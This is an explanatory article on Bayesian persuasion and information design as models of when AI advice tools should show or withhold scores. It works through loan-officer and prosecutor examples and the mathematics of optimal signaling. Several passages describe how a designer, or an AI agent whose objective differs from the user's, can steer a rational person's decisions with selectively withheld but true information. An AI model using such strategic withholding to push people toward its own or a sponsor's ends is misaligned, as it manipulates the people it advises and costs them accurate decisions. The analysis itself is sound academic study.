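# Bayesian persuasion and information design as models of when an AI should show or withhold advice

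## What does it mean to treat AI advice as persuasion?

Bayesian persuasion is a model from economics in which one party influences another's decision only by controlling which true information the other receives. It is part of information design, the study of how rules for who learns what affect people's choices. Economists have applied the model to litigation, lobbying and sales. Since 2022, a small group of researchers has applied it to software that advises people at work, such as risk scores for judges and loan officers. The designer of such a tool must decide in which cases to show its advice, and the model provides a way to calculate this.

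"Persuasion" is a slightly misleading name for this. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the paper that gave the field its name, the persuading party can influence the decision-maker only through information. It cannot pay her or otherwise change what she gains or loses from her choice. The model also doesn't require a conflict of interest, and much of the work on AI advice assumes that the designer and the person want the same outcome.

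### A score that appears on some cases

Suppose a bank's loan officers approve or reject applications with the help of a statistical model. For each application, the model produces an AI assessment, the probability that the applicant will repay, which the bank need not always show the officer. Whoever controls what the officer sees, the bank or the vendor that built the tool, is the *sender*. The officer, who makes the decision, is the *receiver*. The *state of the world* is the fact relevant to her decision that she cannot observe, here whether the applicant will repay. Her *prior* is the probability she assigns to repayment before looking at the screen, and her *posterior* is the probability she assigns afterwards. Assume she approves whenever her posterior is above 50 percent, her *action threshold*.

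Suppose that of every 100 loan applications, the model gives 40 a 90 percent chance of repayment, 40 a 60 percent chance, and 20 a 20 percent chance. Suppose these scores are also calibrated, so 90 percent of applicants with a score of 90 percent repay, and likewise for the other scores. The bank considers two policies. A "good news" policy shows the score only when it is 90 percent. A "clear cases" policy shows the score when it is 90 or 20 percent and leaves the screen blank when it is 60 percent.

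| AI assessment | Applications | Repaid | "Good news" policy | "Clear cases" policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | score | score |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | blank | blank |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | blank | score |

In total 64 of the 100 applicants repay, so an officer who knows the bank's record starts with a prior of 64 percent. Under the good news policy her screen is blank on 60 applications, and 28 of those applicants repay. Bayes' rule gives her posterior when she sees a blank screen:

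P(repays | blank) = P(blank | repays) × P(repays) / P(blank) = (28/64 × 0.64) / 0.60 ≈ 0.47

Before the bank bought the tool, she would have approved this applicant, since 64 percent is above her threshold. Now she rejects him only because the tool could have shown a number and didn't. Under the clear cases policy, a blank screen puts her estimate at 24 out of 40, or 60 percent, so she approves.

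A *signal* is anything the receiver observes from the sender, including the absence of advice. How much the officer learns from a blank screen depends on what the policy would have displayed had the assessment been different. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, illustrate the general point with hiring. A manager may react quite differently to a "hire" recommendation from an algorithm that recommends everybody than to one from an algorithm that recommends a few. Their algorithm can recommend hiring, recommend against it, or make no recommendation, and they distinguish the manager's decision when it makes no recommendation from the decision she would make if the firm had no algorithm. Hiding the advice on a case may not return a person to her unaided judgment, as the loan officer example above shows, though designers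 often assume it does.

A *signaling scheme* is a policy expressed as a set of probabilities, one for each signal in each state. Under the good news policy, the screen has a 36/64 chance (about 56 percent) of displaying a score if the applicant will repay, and a 4/36 chance (about 11 percent) if the applicant will default. Otherwise it stays blank. These two probabilities define the scheme, and together with the prior they determine what the officer can infer from the screen. A *show-or-withhold policy* is a signaling scheme that either shows the person the AI's advice on a case or withholds it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the whole scheme a "signal" and what the receiver sees a "signal realization", while writers on AI advice tend to call the scheme a disclosure mechanism, a recommendation rule or a policy.

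Neither the bank nor the officer knows whether the applicant will repay, so the bank cannot send different signals depending on repayment. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest defining the state as the most informative thing the sender could find out. The sender then chooses how much to blur it. For an AI tool, the state is the assessment. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) defines policies this way, as rules that give the probability of each signal for every possible assessment. If the assessments are calibrated, the officer can work out the chance of repayment by averaging the assessments behind a signal. The good news policy *pools* the 60 percent and 20 percent applications, meaning that it sends one signal for both. Forty applications at 60 percent and twenty at 20 percent average 47 percent, the figure Bayes' rule gave.

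The officer usually has information of her own. Suppose she has interviewed the applicant and formed a good impression, one that is twice as common among people who repay as among people who default, whatever the model's assessment of them. The blank screen left her with odds of repayment of 28 to 32. The interview doubles them to 56 to 32, a posterior of about 64 percent, so she approves. The effect of a policy therefore depends on what else the person knows, which the designer normally cannot see. The doubling is legitimate only if the interview tells her something the model did not already have. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), a study of an AI risk score for loan specialists, allows the person's impression and the score to overlap, in which case simply combining the two would count some of the evidence twice.

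### The order of play

Dreyfuss and Hoong's model of the loan desk has almost the same sequence of moves as an earlier model of judges and doctors, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), by McLaughlin and Spiess. Spelled out for an advice policy, it goes like this:

1. The designer fixes the policy, and the person learns what it is.
2. A case arrives. Its true state is unknown to everyone, and the person forms her own impression of it.
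3. The AI assesses the case.
4. The policy converts the assessment into a signal: the exact score, some coarser message, or nothing.
5. The person updates her beliefs and decides. The outcome follows, and with it the gains or losses to both sides.

The model depends on step 1 coming before step 3. *Commitment* means that the sender fixes the signaling scheme before seeing the case and cannot depart from it afterwards. The good news policy works only if nobody can change what it does with a particular applicant. Suppose the bank's sales staff, who want as many approvals as possible, could override it case by case. They would start by revealing the 60 percent applications, because those applicants get a blank screen and a rejection under the policy, whereas an officer who saw "60 percent" would approve. Once the staff reveal every 60, a blank screen can only mean 20 percent, and the officers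 will learn to read it that way. The staff would also be tempted to put "90 percent" on the 20s, and officers who suspected this would have no reason to believe a 90.

Earlier economic models of communication mostly did not assume commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast their model with Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's, where the sender can say anything without penalty, and with those of Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, where he must tell the truth but may leave some of it out. They also prove that a sender with commitment does at least as well as he would in any of these settings. So even where commitment fails, the theory gives an upper limit on what the sender could gain by communicating.

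### What "honest" means in the theory

Honesty in this model requires only that the sender, once the assessment is in, follow the scheme he chose in advance. That scheme may reveal a great deal, very little or nothing. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a prosecutor can choose which investigation to run, but he "must honestly report the signal realization to the judge". They add that the sender can neither distort nor conceal the result once he knows it.

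A tool can hide scores without breaking that rule, as long as its policy prescribes a blank screen for those cases. It would break the rule by blanking the screen on an application for which the policy prescribes a score, or by displaying 90 where the model computed 60.

The same reasoning covers vague messages. Suppose that the bank replaces the number with the words "likely to repay" for every assessment of 60 percent or more. The message is true, and an officer who knows the rule can work out that it means a 75 percent probability, since 60 of those 80 applicants repay. But she can no longer tell a 90 from a 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the requirement can be loosened without changing the possible outcomes. The sender may see the result in private and report it as vaguely as he likes, provided that the report is verifiably true and the receiver knows what kind of test he ran.

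In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study software that picks out a few items from a long file, such as a résumé, for a person to read. Every item shown is real, but they note that a designer with different aims could still deceive the reader by leaving out the items that matter most, and they liken this to Bayesian persuasion. "Deceive" seems fair for a reader who takes the selection at face value, but the standard theory assumes a reader who knows the selection rule and can allow for it.

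### Why deployed software resembles a committed sender

The commitment assumption fits software better than it fits most human advisers, who find it hard to bind themselves. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) models AI companies as senders who commit to a rule for carrying on a conversation. One example it gives of such a commitment is fixing the weights of one version of a language model (the numbers set by training) and deploying it. After release, the developer's wishes about a particular loan applicant can't affect what the loan officer sees. A show-or-withhold policy is simpler still, and is often just a threshold that the tool applies in the same way to every case.

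Kamenica and Gentzkow had already listed human institutions that work this way. A school that gives coarse grades knows more about its students than the grades reveal, and an agency that rates hospitals picks a scoring procedure before it scores any of them. Like a bank whose model scores every application, these institutions cannot avoid learning the details, but they can commit to a rule for publishing them. Dughmi and Xu's *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016) mentions that commitment can also emerge by itself when the same parties deal with each other over a long period, so that it stands in for a reputation for credibility. This argument fits a loan officer, who handles hundreds of applications and eventually hears which borrowers paid, much better than a patient who consults a diagnostic tool once.

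The analogy is weak because frozen weights bind only until the next release, and an administrator may be able to change the threshold for displaying a score in a minute. Some models allow for commitments that hold only some of the time. *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment* (2026) cites one by Min, in which the sender's commitment binds with a given probability, and another by Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, in which the sender has some chance of influencing the study that is supposed to inform the receiver. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) drops commitment altogether. Its sender gathers evidence privately, then chooses what to disclose, and under fairly general conditions does as well as a fully committed sender. However, the disclosures in that model are verifiable, whereas an officer who sees "90 percent" on a screen cannot check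 it on the spot.

The other weak point is that commitment in this theory requires both that the sender cannot depart from the policy and that the receiver knows the policy. Shipping software meets the first condition with almost no extra effort, but it doesn't tell users what the policy is. A person who has never learned when the tool withholds advice cannot make the calculation that took the loan officer from 64 to 47 percent.

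The sender can also be an AI system. In Yachbes and Tardos (2026), *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, the AI agent itself holds the information, has an objective that differs from the user's, and commits to a scheme just as the bank does. Collina and colleagues mostly treat the companies as the strategic parties but remark that AI systems that train other AI systems could take their place. The mathematics is the same, but when the sender is an AI system, there may be nobody who chose the objective behind the advice policy and can be asked about it.

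### Where the idea came from

The mathematics of Bayesian persuasion predates the name. Kamenica and Gentzkow credit Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, whose 1995 book on repeated games studies how much a player gains from knowing which game is being played when the other player does not. In their setting the same game repeats forever and only the long-run average payoff counts, so the immediate payoffs from the informed player's early moves don't matter, and those moves serve only as signals. Deciding how much to reveal through them is mathematically the same problem as deciding how much a committed sender should reveal. In 2007, Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo studied what a party gains by controlling the flow of public information when there are two possible states. In 2010, Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal worked out the best disclosure rule for a sender who commits in advance, under particular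 assumptions about what each side wants. Guo and Spiess credit them with the finding that such a rule typically sorts states into coarse groups.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) gave a general model of persuasion that allows the sender and receiver to have any preferences. They reduced the sender's problem to choosing a distribution of posteriors whose average is the prior, a condition known as Bayes plausibility. Computer scientists then asked how hard it is to find the best signaling scheme. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (Dughmi and Xu, 2015) treats a signaling scheme as an algorithm that takes a description of the state and returns a signal, possibly with some randomness. This makes it natural to ask about algorithms that advise people.

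McLaughlin and Spiess took that step in their 2022 paper, whose main examples are a judge setting bail and a doctor deciding whether to order a test. The decision-maker in their model wants to avoid being wrong after going against the algorithm, so they consider a tool that withholds risk scores in the middle of the range. They assume she treats a withheld score as the average risk over the withheld range, and they describe the approach as an adaptation of Bayesian persuasion. Two 2025 papers used more of the theory and tested policies on people. Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 150 loan specialists and compared an exact AI score with messages reporting only whether the score was above or below a cutoff. Agarwal and colleagues had online participants judge whether statements were true. Their designer could choose any disclosure rule and could also have the AI decide some cases alone.

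Agarwal and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, their paper and Dreyfuss and Hoong's are the first to apply information design to collaboration between people and AI. But Dreyfuss and Hoong list McLaughlin and Spiess among their predecessors, and the January 2024 version of McLaughlin and Spiess's 2022 paper already cites Kamenica and Gentzkow for the idea of coarsening a score strategically. On that evidence, McLaughlin and Spiess deserve credit for the idea, and the two 2025 papers for the first experiments to apply it.

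## How far can honest signals move a rational decision-maker?

A committed sender can have considerable power over a receiver, even though he cannot lie and she knows his policy. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's opening example, a prosecutor gets a judge to convict twice as often as she would if she knew the full truth.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts when she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, which is her action threshold. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor then designs an investigation by choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the full result.

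If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge's probability of guilt stays at 0.3 and she acquits everybody. If it always uncovers the truth, she convicts only the guilty, who are 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation reveals part of the truth and has two possible results, which Kamenica and Gentzkow label i and g. A guilty defendant always produces g. An innocent defendant produces i with probability 4/7 and g with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, 40 of the 70 innocent ones get i, while the other 30 get g along with all 30 guilty ones. Half of the defendants with result g are guilty, so a judge who sees g has a posterior of 0.5 and convicts, which makes the conviction rate 60 percent.

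At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the sender prefers. This assumption has little effect on the result. If 29 innocent defendants got g instead of 30, her posterior would be 30/59, just over one half, and the prosecutor would still win 59 cases out of 100.

The judge reasons correctly. She knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to maximize convictions. She still convicts 60 percent of defendants because each g signal meets her standard of proof.

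### The same scheme with a blank screen

Suppose the prosecutor is replaced by software that already knows whether the defendant is guilty, and whose designer wants convictions. (No real tool knows this; the case of an uncertain AI comes later in the section.) The designer adopts a show-or-withhold policy in which the screen displays an exculpatory finding for 4/7 of innocent defendants and stays blank for the remaining innocent defendants and all guilty ones.

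The judge sees the exculpatory finding in 40 of 100 cases and acquits. In the other 60 she sees a blank screen. Thirty of those defendants are guilty, so her posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 and she convicts. The conviction rate rises from 0 to 60 percent, even though everything the software displays is true and favors the defendant. The convictions depend on the judge knowing the software's policy, since a judge who read nothing into a blank screen would keep her prior of 0.3 and acquit.

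In the 2009 working-paper version, Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that an honest signal can be read in two formally equivalent ways, as a test that the sender chooses to run or as a disclosure rule that he applies to something he knows. Legally, the two are quite different. The prosecutor who runs the imperfect test never learns which of the g defendants are innocent, whereas the software has an exculpatory finding on 30 of them and withholds it. A human prosecutor who did that would violate *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruling that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite this ruling as a reason to think that real prosecutors are committed to reporting what they find.

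The table gives the judge's record over 100 defendants.

| Policy | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best scheme | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

Under the prosecutor's scheme the judge is right 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had no information. The scheme does inform her, since it clears 40 innocent defendants beyond doubt, but she would have acquitted them anyway. Its effect is that she convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones.

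The equality holds for any prior probability of guilt p below one half. Yachbes and Tardos show that the judge's correct convictions then make up a share p of all cases and her correct acquittals a share 1 − 2p. Her accuracy is therefore 1 − p, the same as if she always acquitted. Their model also covers a receiver who answers many yes-or-no questions at once. If the answers are independent, she still gains nothing. If they are correlated, she can gain something, but never more than half the gap between her unaided accuracy and perfect accuracy.

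### The limit is the prior divided by the threshold

The judge in the example cares equally about both kinds of error. A judge who thought a wrongful conviction worse would demand more certainty, so the prosecutor could win fewer convictions.

Write p for the prior, t for the action threshold, with p below t, and q for the probability that the receiver acts. Whenever she acts, her posterior is at least t. So among the cases where she acts, the state must hold in at least a fraction t, which means that "she acts and the state holds" has a probability of at least t × q. But the state only holds with probability p in the first place. Hence t × q ≤ p, or

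q ≤ p / t

Yachbes and Tardos prove the limit for a threshold of one half, where it is 2p. A fully informed sender can always reach p/t by sending the "act" signal every time the state holds, and with probability p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p)) when it does not. For the prosecutor, this probability is (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.7), or 3/7, as before.

With a prior of 0.3, the limit falls quickly as the judge becomes more demanding:

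| Judge's threshold | Most convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 3 |
| Certainty | 30 | 0 |

If a decision-maker acts only when the probability of a state is at least t, an honest sender can raise the rate of action to at most 1/t times the rate at which the state holds. If only 5 percent of defendants were guilty, no scheme could get a judge with a threshold of 0.5 to convict more than 10 percent. A sender can inflate the rate of action most when people act on weak evidence, as when ordering a cheap medical test, and hardly at all when they require near certainty.

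The same argument gives an upper limit for a sender who wants to prevent an action that the receiver takes by default. The sender can get the receiver to refuse in at most (1 − p)/(1 − t) of cases. The loan officer in the earlier example had a prior of 64 percent and a threshold of 50 percent. A bank that wanted to cut its lending, and knew for certain who would repay, could therefore get her to reject at most 0.36/0.5, or 72 percent, of applications.

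### Beliefs have to average out

Under the prosecutor's scheme, the judge's posterior is 0 in 40 percent of cases and 0.5 in 60 percent, so its average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is her prior. The average posterior equals the prior under every scheme, a property called Bayes plausibility. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the prosecutor sorts them all into groups. The judge's posterior for each group is the share of guilty people in it. Any sorting leaves 30 guilty people in total, so the average posterior across the 100 defendants is always 0.3.

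So nobody can raise a rational person's beliefs on average. The prosecutor can raise the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.5 for some defendants only by lowering it for others. He gains from this only because the judge acquits at 0.3 as well as at 0, so lowering the belief loses him no convictions.

Bayes plausibility is also the only restriction, since some signaling scheme can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's construction, the probability of sending a signal in a given state is the posterior the signal should produce for that state, times the signal's overall frequency, divided by the state's prior probability. For example, a designer may want the judge's belief in guilt to end at either 0.1 or 0.9. With a prior of 0.3, her belief must be 0.9 a quarter of the time and 0.1 otherwise, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. The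 designer therefore sends the "0.9" signal for 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3, or 75 percent, of guilty defendants and for 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.7, or about 4 percent, of innocent ones. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, call this result the Aumann–Maschler splitting lemma, because a scheme splits the prior into posteriors.

### Reading the best scheme off a graph

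The splitting result lets us analyze the sender's problem on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the receiver's posterior, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the sender's expected payoff at that posterior. The prosecutor's graph is a step, with a payoff of 0 for every posterior below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards.

Suppose a straight line joins two points of the graph, and the prior lies somewhere between them. The sender can split the prior into the posteriors at the two ends, and his expected payoff is then the height of the line at the prior. He does best with the line that is highest there. Repeating this for every prior traces out the smallest concave function that never falls below the graph, like a string pulled tight over the top of it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this curve the *concave closure*, and Aumann and Maschler called it the *concavification* of the payoff function. Its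 height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can get from any honest scheme.

For the prosecutor, the string rises in a straight line from the origin to the corner of the step, at a posterior of 0.5 and a payoff of 1, and then runs flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. The two posteriors to aim for are the ends of the sloping segment, 0 and 0.5. The prior lies three fifths of the way from 0 to 0.5, so 60 percent of cases should end at 0.5. If the judge's threshold were t instead, the string would rise to the corner at t with a slope of 1/t, so its height at a prior p below t would be p/t.

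The graph is two-dimensional with two possible states and three-dimensional with three. With more than three states it can't be drawn, but the theorem still holds.

### When there is anything to gain

The sender gains from persuasion exactly when the string lies above the graph of his payoff at the prior. The prosecutor gains at every prior between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5 and above, the judge convicts without further evidence, so the prosecutor should reveal nothing. For two payoff shapes, the best policy is the same at every prior. Revealing nothing is best if the sender's payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, because the string then lies along the graph, and full disclosure is best if the payoff is strictly convex.

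If the sender's payoff is linear in the receiver's belief, disclosure doesn't change his average payoff. Suppose that the loan officer, instead of approving or rejecting, sets a credit limit of $10,000 times her probability that the customer will repay, and that the bank wants high limits. With a prior of 0.3, the average limit is $3,000 under full disclosure, partial disclosure or silence, because the average posterior always equals the prior. When she can only approve or reject, the bank can gain from honest signals because a small change in belief at the threshold flips her decision.

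Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a test that doesn't require a graph. The sender benefits if there is some news he would rather share than have the receiver act on her prior, and if the receiver strictly prefers her default action at the prior, so that weak evidence against it won't change her choice. When she has finitely many options, the second condition holds at almost every prior. So in yes-or-no decisions, a sender who cares only about the outcome and doesn't already get the one he wants can nearly always do better than silence.

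Two features of the prosecutor's scheme hold in many other persuasion problems. First, when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain it is right. The judge never acquits a guilty defendant, because putting that defendant in the g group would have raised the group's share of guilty defendants. Second, when the receiver does what the sender wants, she typically has only just enough reason to do so. If the evidence against the g group were stronger than necessary, the prosecutor could add another innocent defendant to it.

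The best scheme, which aims for a posterior of 0.5, would produce no convictions if the judge's threshold were really 0.52. The prosecutor can guard against this by aiming for 0.55, which still convicts 0.3/0.55, or about 55 percent, of defendants. Gradwohl and colleagues study the general problem of a sender who knows the receiver's preferences only to within a small margin and either plans for the worst case or tries to minimize his regret. They prove that, except in special cases, his payoff stays close to what he would get with exact knowledge.

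Their main example is one of the exceptions. A job candidate, equally likely to be qualified or not, chooses which references the recruiter contacts. The recruiter can reject her, offer a short-term contract or offer a long-term one, which are worth 0, 0.1 and 1 to her. If he is exactly indifferent between the two contracts when he knows she is qualified, and breaks the tie in her favor, revealing everything earns her 0.5 on average. If he instead prefers the short-term contract even slightly, no evidence will get her the long-term one, and her best average payoff drops below 0.1. Exceptions like this arise when the receiver would take the action the sender hopes for only when indifferent.

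### A recommendation is enough

Instead of g and i, the prosecutor could send the words "convict" and "acquit" with the same probabilities, and the judge would follow the advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is always possible. For any scheme, there is another that achieves the same result for the sender using only recommended actions as signals, and the receiver obeys every recommendation. To see why, suppose that several different signals all lead the receiver to approve a loan. If the sender replaces them all with the word "approve", the receiver knows only that one of them occurred. Approving was her best choice after each, so it is still her best choice.

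So when the receiver's decision is yes or no, the sender never needs more than two signals, and one of them can be a blank screen. A tool that shows either one fixed message or nothing can get the designer as high a payoff as any dashboard, but the receiver may well be better off with the exact scores, as the judge is.

### When the AI is uncertain too

The limit p/t assumes that the sender knows the truth. An AI tool has only its assessment, so the limit is too high. In the loan example, suppose the tool gives 40 applicants a 90 percent chance of repaying, 40 a 60 percent chance and 20 a 20 percent chance. A bank that wants rejections should withhold the assessment for everyone rated 60 or 20 percent and for five of those rated 90 percent. On average, 32.5 of these 65 applicants will repay, which is exactly half, and the officer rejects them all. She therefore rejects 65 percent of applications,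 compared with the 72 percent that a bank could reach if it knew who would repay.

It is no longer enough for the posteriors to average to the prior. Posteriors of 90 percent on 70 applications and about 3 percent on the other 30 would average 64 percent, but the bank can't produce them, because a policy can only merge assessments into averages and only 40 applications have an assessment as high as 90 percent. According to Agarwal and colleagues, some disclosure policy produces a given distribution of posteriors if and only if that distribution is a *mean-preserving contraction* of the distribution of the AI's calibrated assessments. This means it must have the same average and be no more spread out.

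Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, formally define a mean-preserving contraction. Let F and G be two cumulative distribution functions on the interval from 0 to 1, so that F(x) is the probability of a value of at most x. F is a mean-preserving contraction of G if, for every x, the area under F from 0 to x is at most the area under G over the same range, and the two areas are equal at x = 1. They also show that this is a sensible measure of information, because any decision-maker who cares only about the average state would rather have signals with distribution G than with distribution F. The mathematics goes back to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya in 1929 and to Blackwell in 1951. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion*, used it to characterize the posterior averages that a signal can induce.

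Suppose the AI's assessments of the chance of repayment are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and loan officers approve when they think that chance is at least 0.7. The sender is a vendor who earns a fee on each approval.

- With no information the officers stay at 0.5 and approve nothing.
- Under full disclosure they approve whenever the assessment is 0.7 or more, which is 30 percent of the time.
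- If the vendor sends one signal for every assessment above 0.4, the average behind this signal is halfway between 0.4 and 1, or 0.7. The officers approve all these applications, 60 percent of the total.

No policy can get more than 60 percent of applications approved. If the officers approve a share q, the average assessment in that group is highest when it consists of the top q, whose average is 1 − q/2. That average must be at least 0.7, so q is at most 0.6. The formula p/t would have allowed 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent, but only if the other 29 percent had no chance at all of repaying, and the AI almost never sees such a case. This split also fails the formal test, because the area under its cumulative distribution from 0 to 0.2 would be 0.057, more than the 0.02 that the assessments themselves give. Kamenica and Gentzkow warn about this mistake in their example of a firm that offers trials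 of its product. Drawing the tight string over a graph of the average state, instead of the full belief, correctly shows whether the sender can gain, but the height of the string is only an upper limit on how much.

The vendor can run this scheme as a show-or-withhold policy by displaying the exact score below 0.4 and leaving the screen blank above it. To an officer, this looks like a cautious tool that interrupts only to warn about weak applications. To get the full 60 percent approval rate, the vendor must also hide the highest scores, because applicants at 0.95 raise the average of the hidden group enough to include those at 0.45. If the vendor displayed every score above 0.9 to impress the officers, the blank screen could cover only scores from 0.5 to 0.9, which average 0.7, and the approval rate would fall to 50 percent.

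The officer's loss from this policy depends on her stakes. A threshold of 0.7 is right for someone who gains 3 for each loan that is repaid and loses 7 for each default. Under full disclosure she approves 30 of 100 applications, with an average repayment chance of 85 percent, and comes out 45 ahead. Under the vendor's policy she approves 60, of which 42 repay and 18 default. She gains 126 and loses 126, so she does no better than if she had approved nobody. Kolotilin, Li and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* that, in general, a sender who knows the receiver's threshold and wants only to get the receiver to act sets the cutoff so that the receiver is indifferent after good news. They ask why the receiver would employ such a sender, since the scheme is then worth nothing to her.

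These calculations assume that the officer's decision depends only on the average assessment behind a signal. Agarwal and colleagues, who estimate the sender's payoff curve from data instead of assuming it, show how this can fail when her own information overlaps with the AI's. In the extreme case, she privately knows everything the AI knows. If a signal means that the assessment is exactly 0.5, she can do no better than a coin toss. If it means that the assessment is either 0 or 1, with equal odds, the average is also 0.5, but she knows which it is and is always right.

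### When the designer does not know the threshold

A vendor with many customers faces officers with different thresholds, and he usually can't tell who is strict. His payoff at a given posterior is then the share of officers whose thresholds are below it, so the step at 0.7 in the graph becomes a smooth curve. The shape of this curve determines how much he reveals.

Suppose assessments are still uniform and most officers are strict, so a share m² of them would approve at a posterior of m. If the vendor reveals nothing, the posterior stays at 0.5 and 25 percent approve. If he reveals every assessment, 33 percent approve, which is the average of m² over the interval. The curve is convex, so full disclosure is his best policy even though he cares only about the number of approvals. Now suppose the officers are lenient and a share 1 − (1 − m)² would approve. This curve is concave, so his best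 policy is to reveal nothing, which gets him 75 percent approvals, compared with 67 percent under full disclosure.

Most real populations probably fall somewhere between, with thresholds bunched around a typical value and a few people at either extreme. The curve is then S-shaped, convex at first and concave afterwards. In *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) prove that the best policy for such a curve is upper censorship, which reveals every state below a cutoff and pools those above it. They also prove that only S-shaped curves make this policy optimal for every distribution of states. For an advice tool, this means showing low scores and leaving the screen blank for high ones, the same policy as the vendor's above with a different cutoff. Many officers now benefit. The lenient ones, whose thresholds lie below the cutoff, can use the exact scores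 to turn down weak applications. Stricter officers reject every application that shows a score, and approve on a blank screen if the average hidden score clears their threshold, often by a clear margin. The cutoff falls as officers in general become more willing to approve, so the vendor reveals less to a workforce that is easier to convince.

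## What does the person lose when the designer wants something else?

The vendor in the loan example cared only about the fee he earned on every approval. His best policy left the loan officer no better off than if she had approved nobody. Many designers have less extreme goals and disagree with the person only about some cases between the strongest and the weakest.

### Two thresholds

As before, the AI's assessments are uniform between 0 and 1, and the officer approves when she thinks the chance of repayment is at least 0.7. The designer now wants her to approve exactly the applications with assessments above his own threshold, c. The officer's gain from each approved application is its assessment minus 0.7, so she gains 0.2 by approving at 0.9 and loses 0.1 by approving at 0.6. Her gain from a rejection is zero.

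The designer's tool displays "approve" for every assessment above c and "reject" for the rest. The average assessment behind "approve" is (1 + c)/2, which is at least 0.7 when c is at least 0.4, so the officer follows the advice. The average behind "reject" is c/2, which is at most 0.5, so she follows that too. For every c from 0.4 to 1, the designer therefore gets exactly the decisions he wants, even though the officer knows his policy and disagrees with it.

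Her average gain per application is the share she approves times the average margin over 0.7:

(1 − c) × ((1 + c)/2 − 0.7) = 0.045 − (c − 0.7)²/2

| Designer's threshold c | Applications approved | Officer's gain per application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 15% | 0.034 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.045 |
| 0.55 | 45% | 0.034 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0 |
| Below 0.4 | 60% | 0 |

The 0.045 in the middle row is also what she would gain from full disclosure. Her loss grows with the square of the gap between the two thresholds. With a gap of 0.05, she loses less than 3 percent of that gain, because the disputed applications are few and all lie close to her own threshold. She loses a quarter of it with a gap of 0.15 and all of it with a gap of 0.3.

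The designer cannot lower the cutoff below 0.4. If he also recommended approval at an assessment of 0.35, the average assessment among recommended applicants would drop below 0.7 and the officer would stop following his recommendations. So a designer who wants everyone above 0.1 approved does best with a cutoff of 0.4, the same as a designer whose own threshold is 0.4. He can raise the cutoff without any such limit, because an officer with a prior of 0.5 already rejects by default, so a designer who wants no loans at all only has to withhold advice.

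The tool could lead the officer to the same decisions without displaying recommendations. With c at 0.55, it could show the exact score below 0.55 and above 0.85, and leave the screen blank in between. The hidden scores average 0.7, so she approves when the screen is blank. She now sees exact scores on 70 percent of applications but gains the same 0.034. How often a tool shows its advice is therefore a poor guide to how much its user loses.

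Guo and Spiess's main model, of software that highlights items in a file, assumes that the designer and user have the same preferences. They suggest that highlighting may still lead to reasonable decisions when those preferences partly diverge, because it reveals real features without manipulating them. The table supports this only when the preferences differ slightly.

### Where the second threshold comes from

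The simplest reason for a designer to want something else is a payment from a sponsor. Suppose the vendor cares about the officer's gain exactly as she does, but also collects a commission f on each approval. He then wants an approval whenever the assessment exceeds 0.7 − f. In these units, a repaid loan earns the officer 0.3 and a default costs her 0.7. A commission of 0.15, half her profit on a good loan, lowers his threshold to 0.55. A commission of 0.3 is enough to eliminate her gain from the tool.

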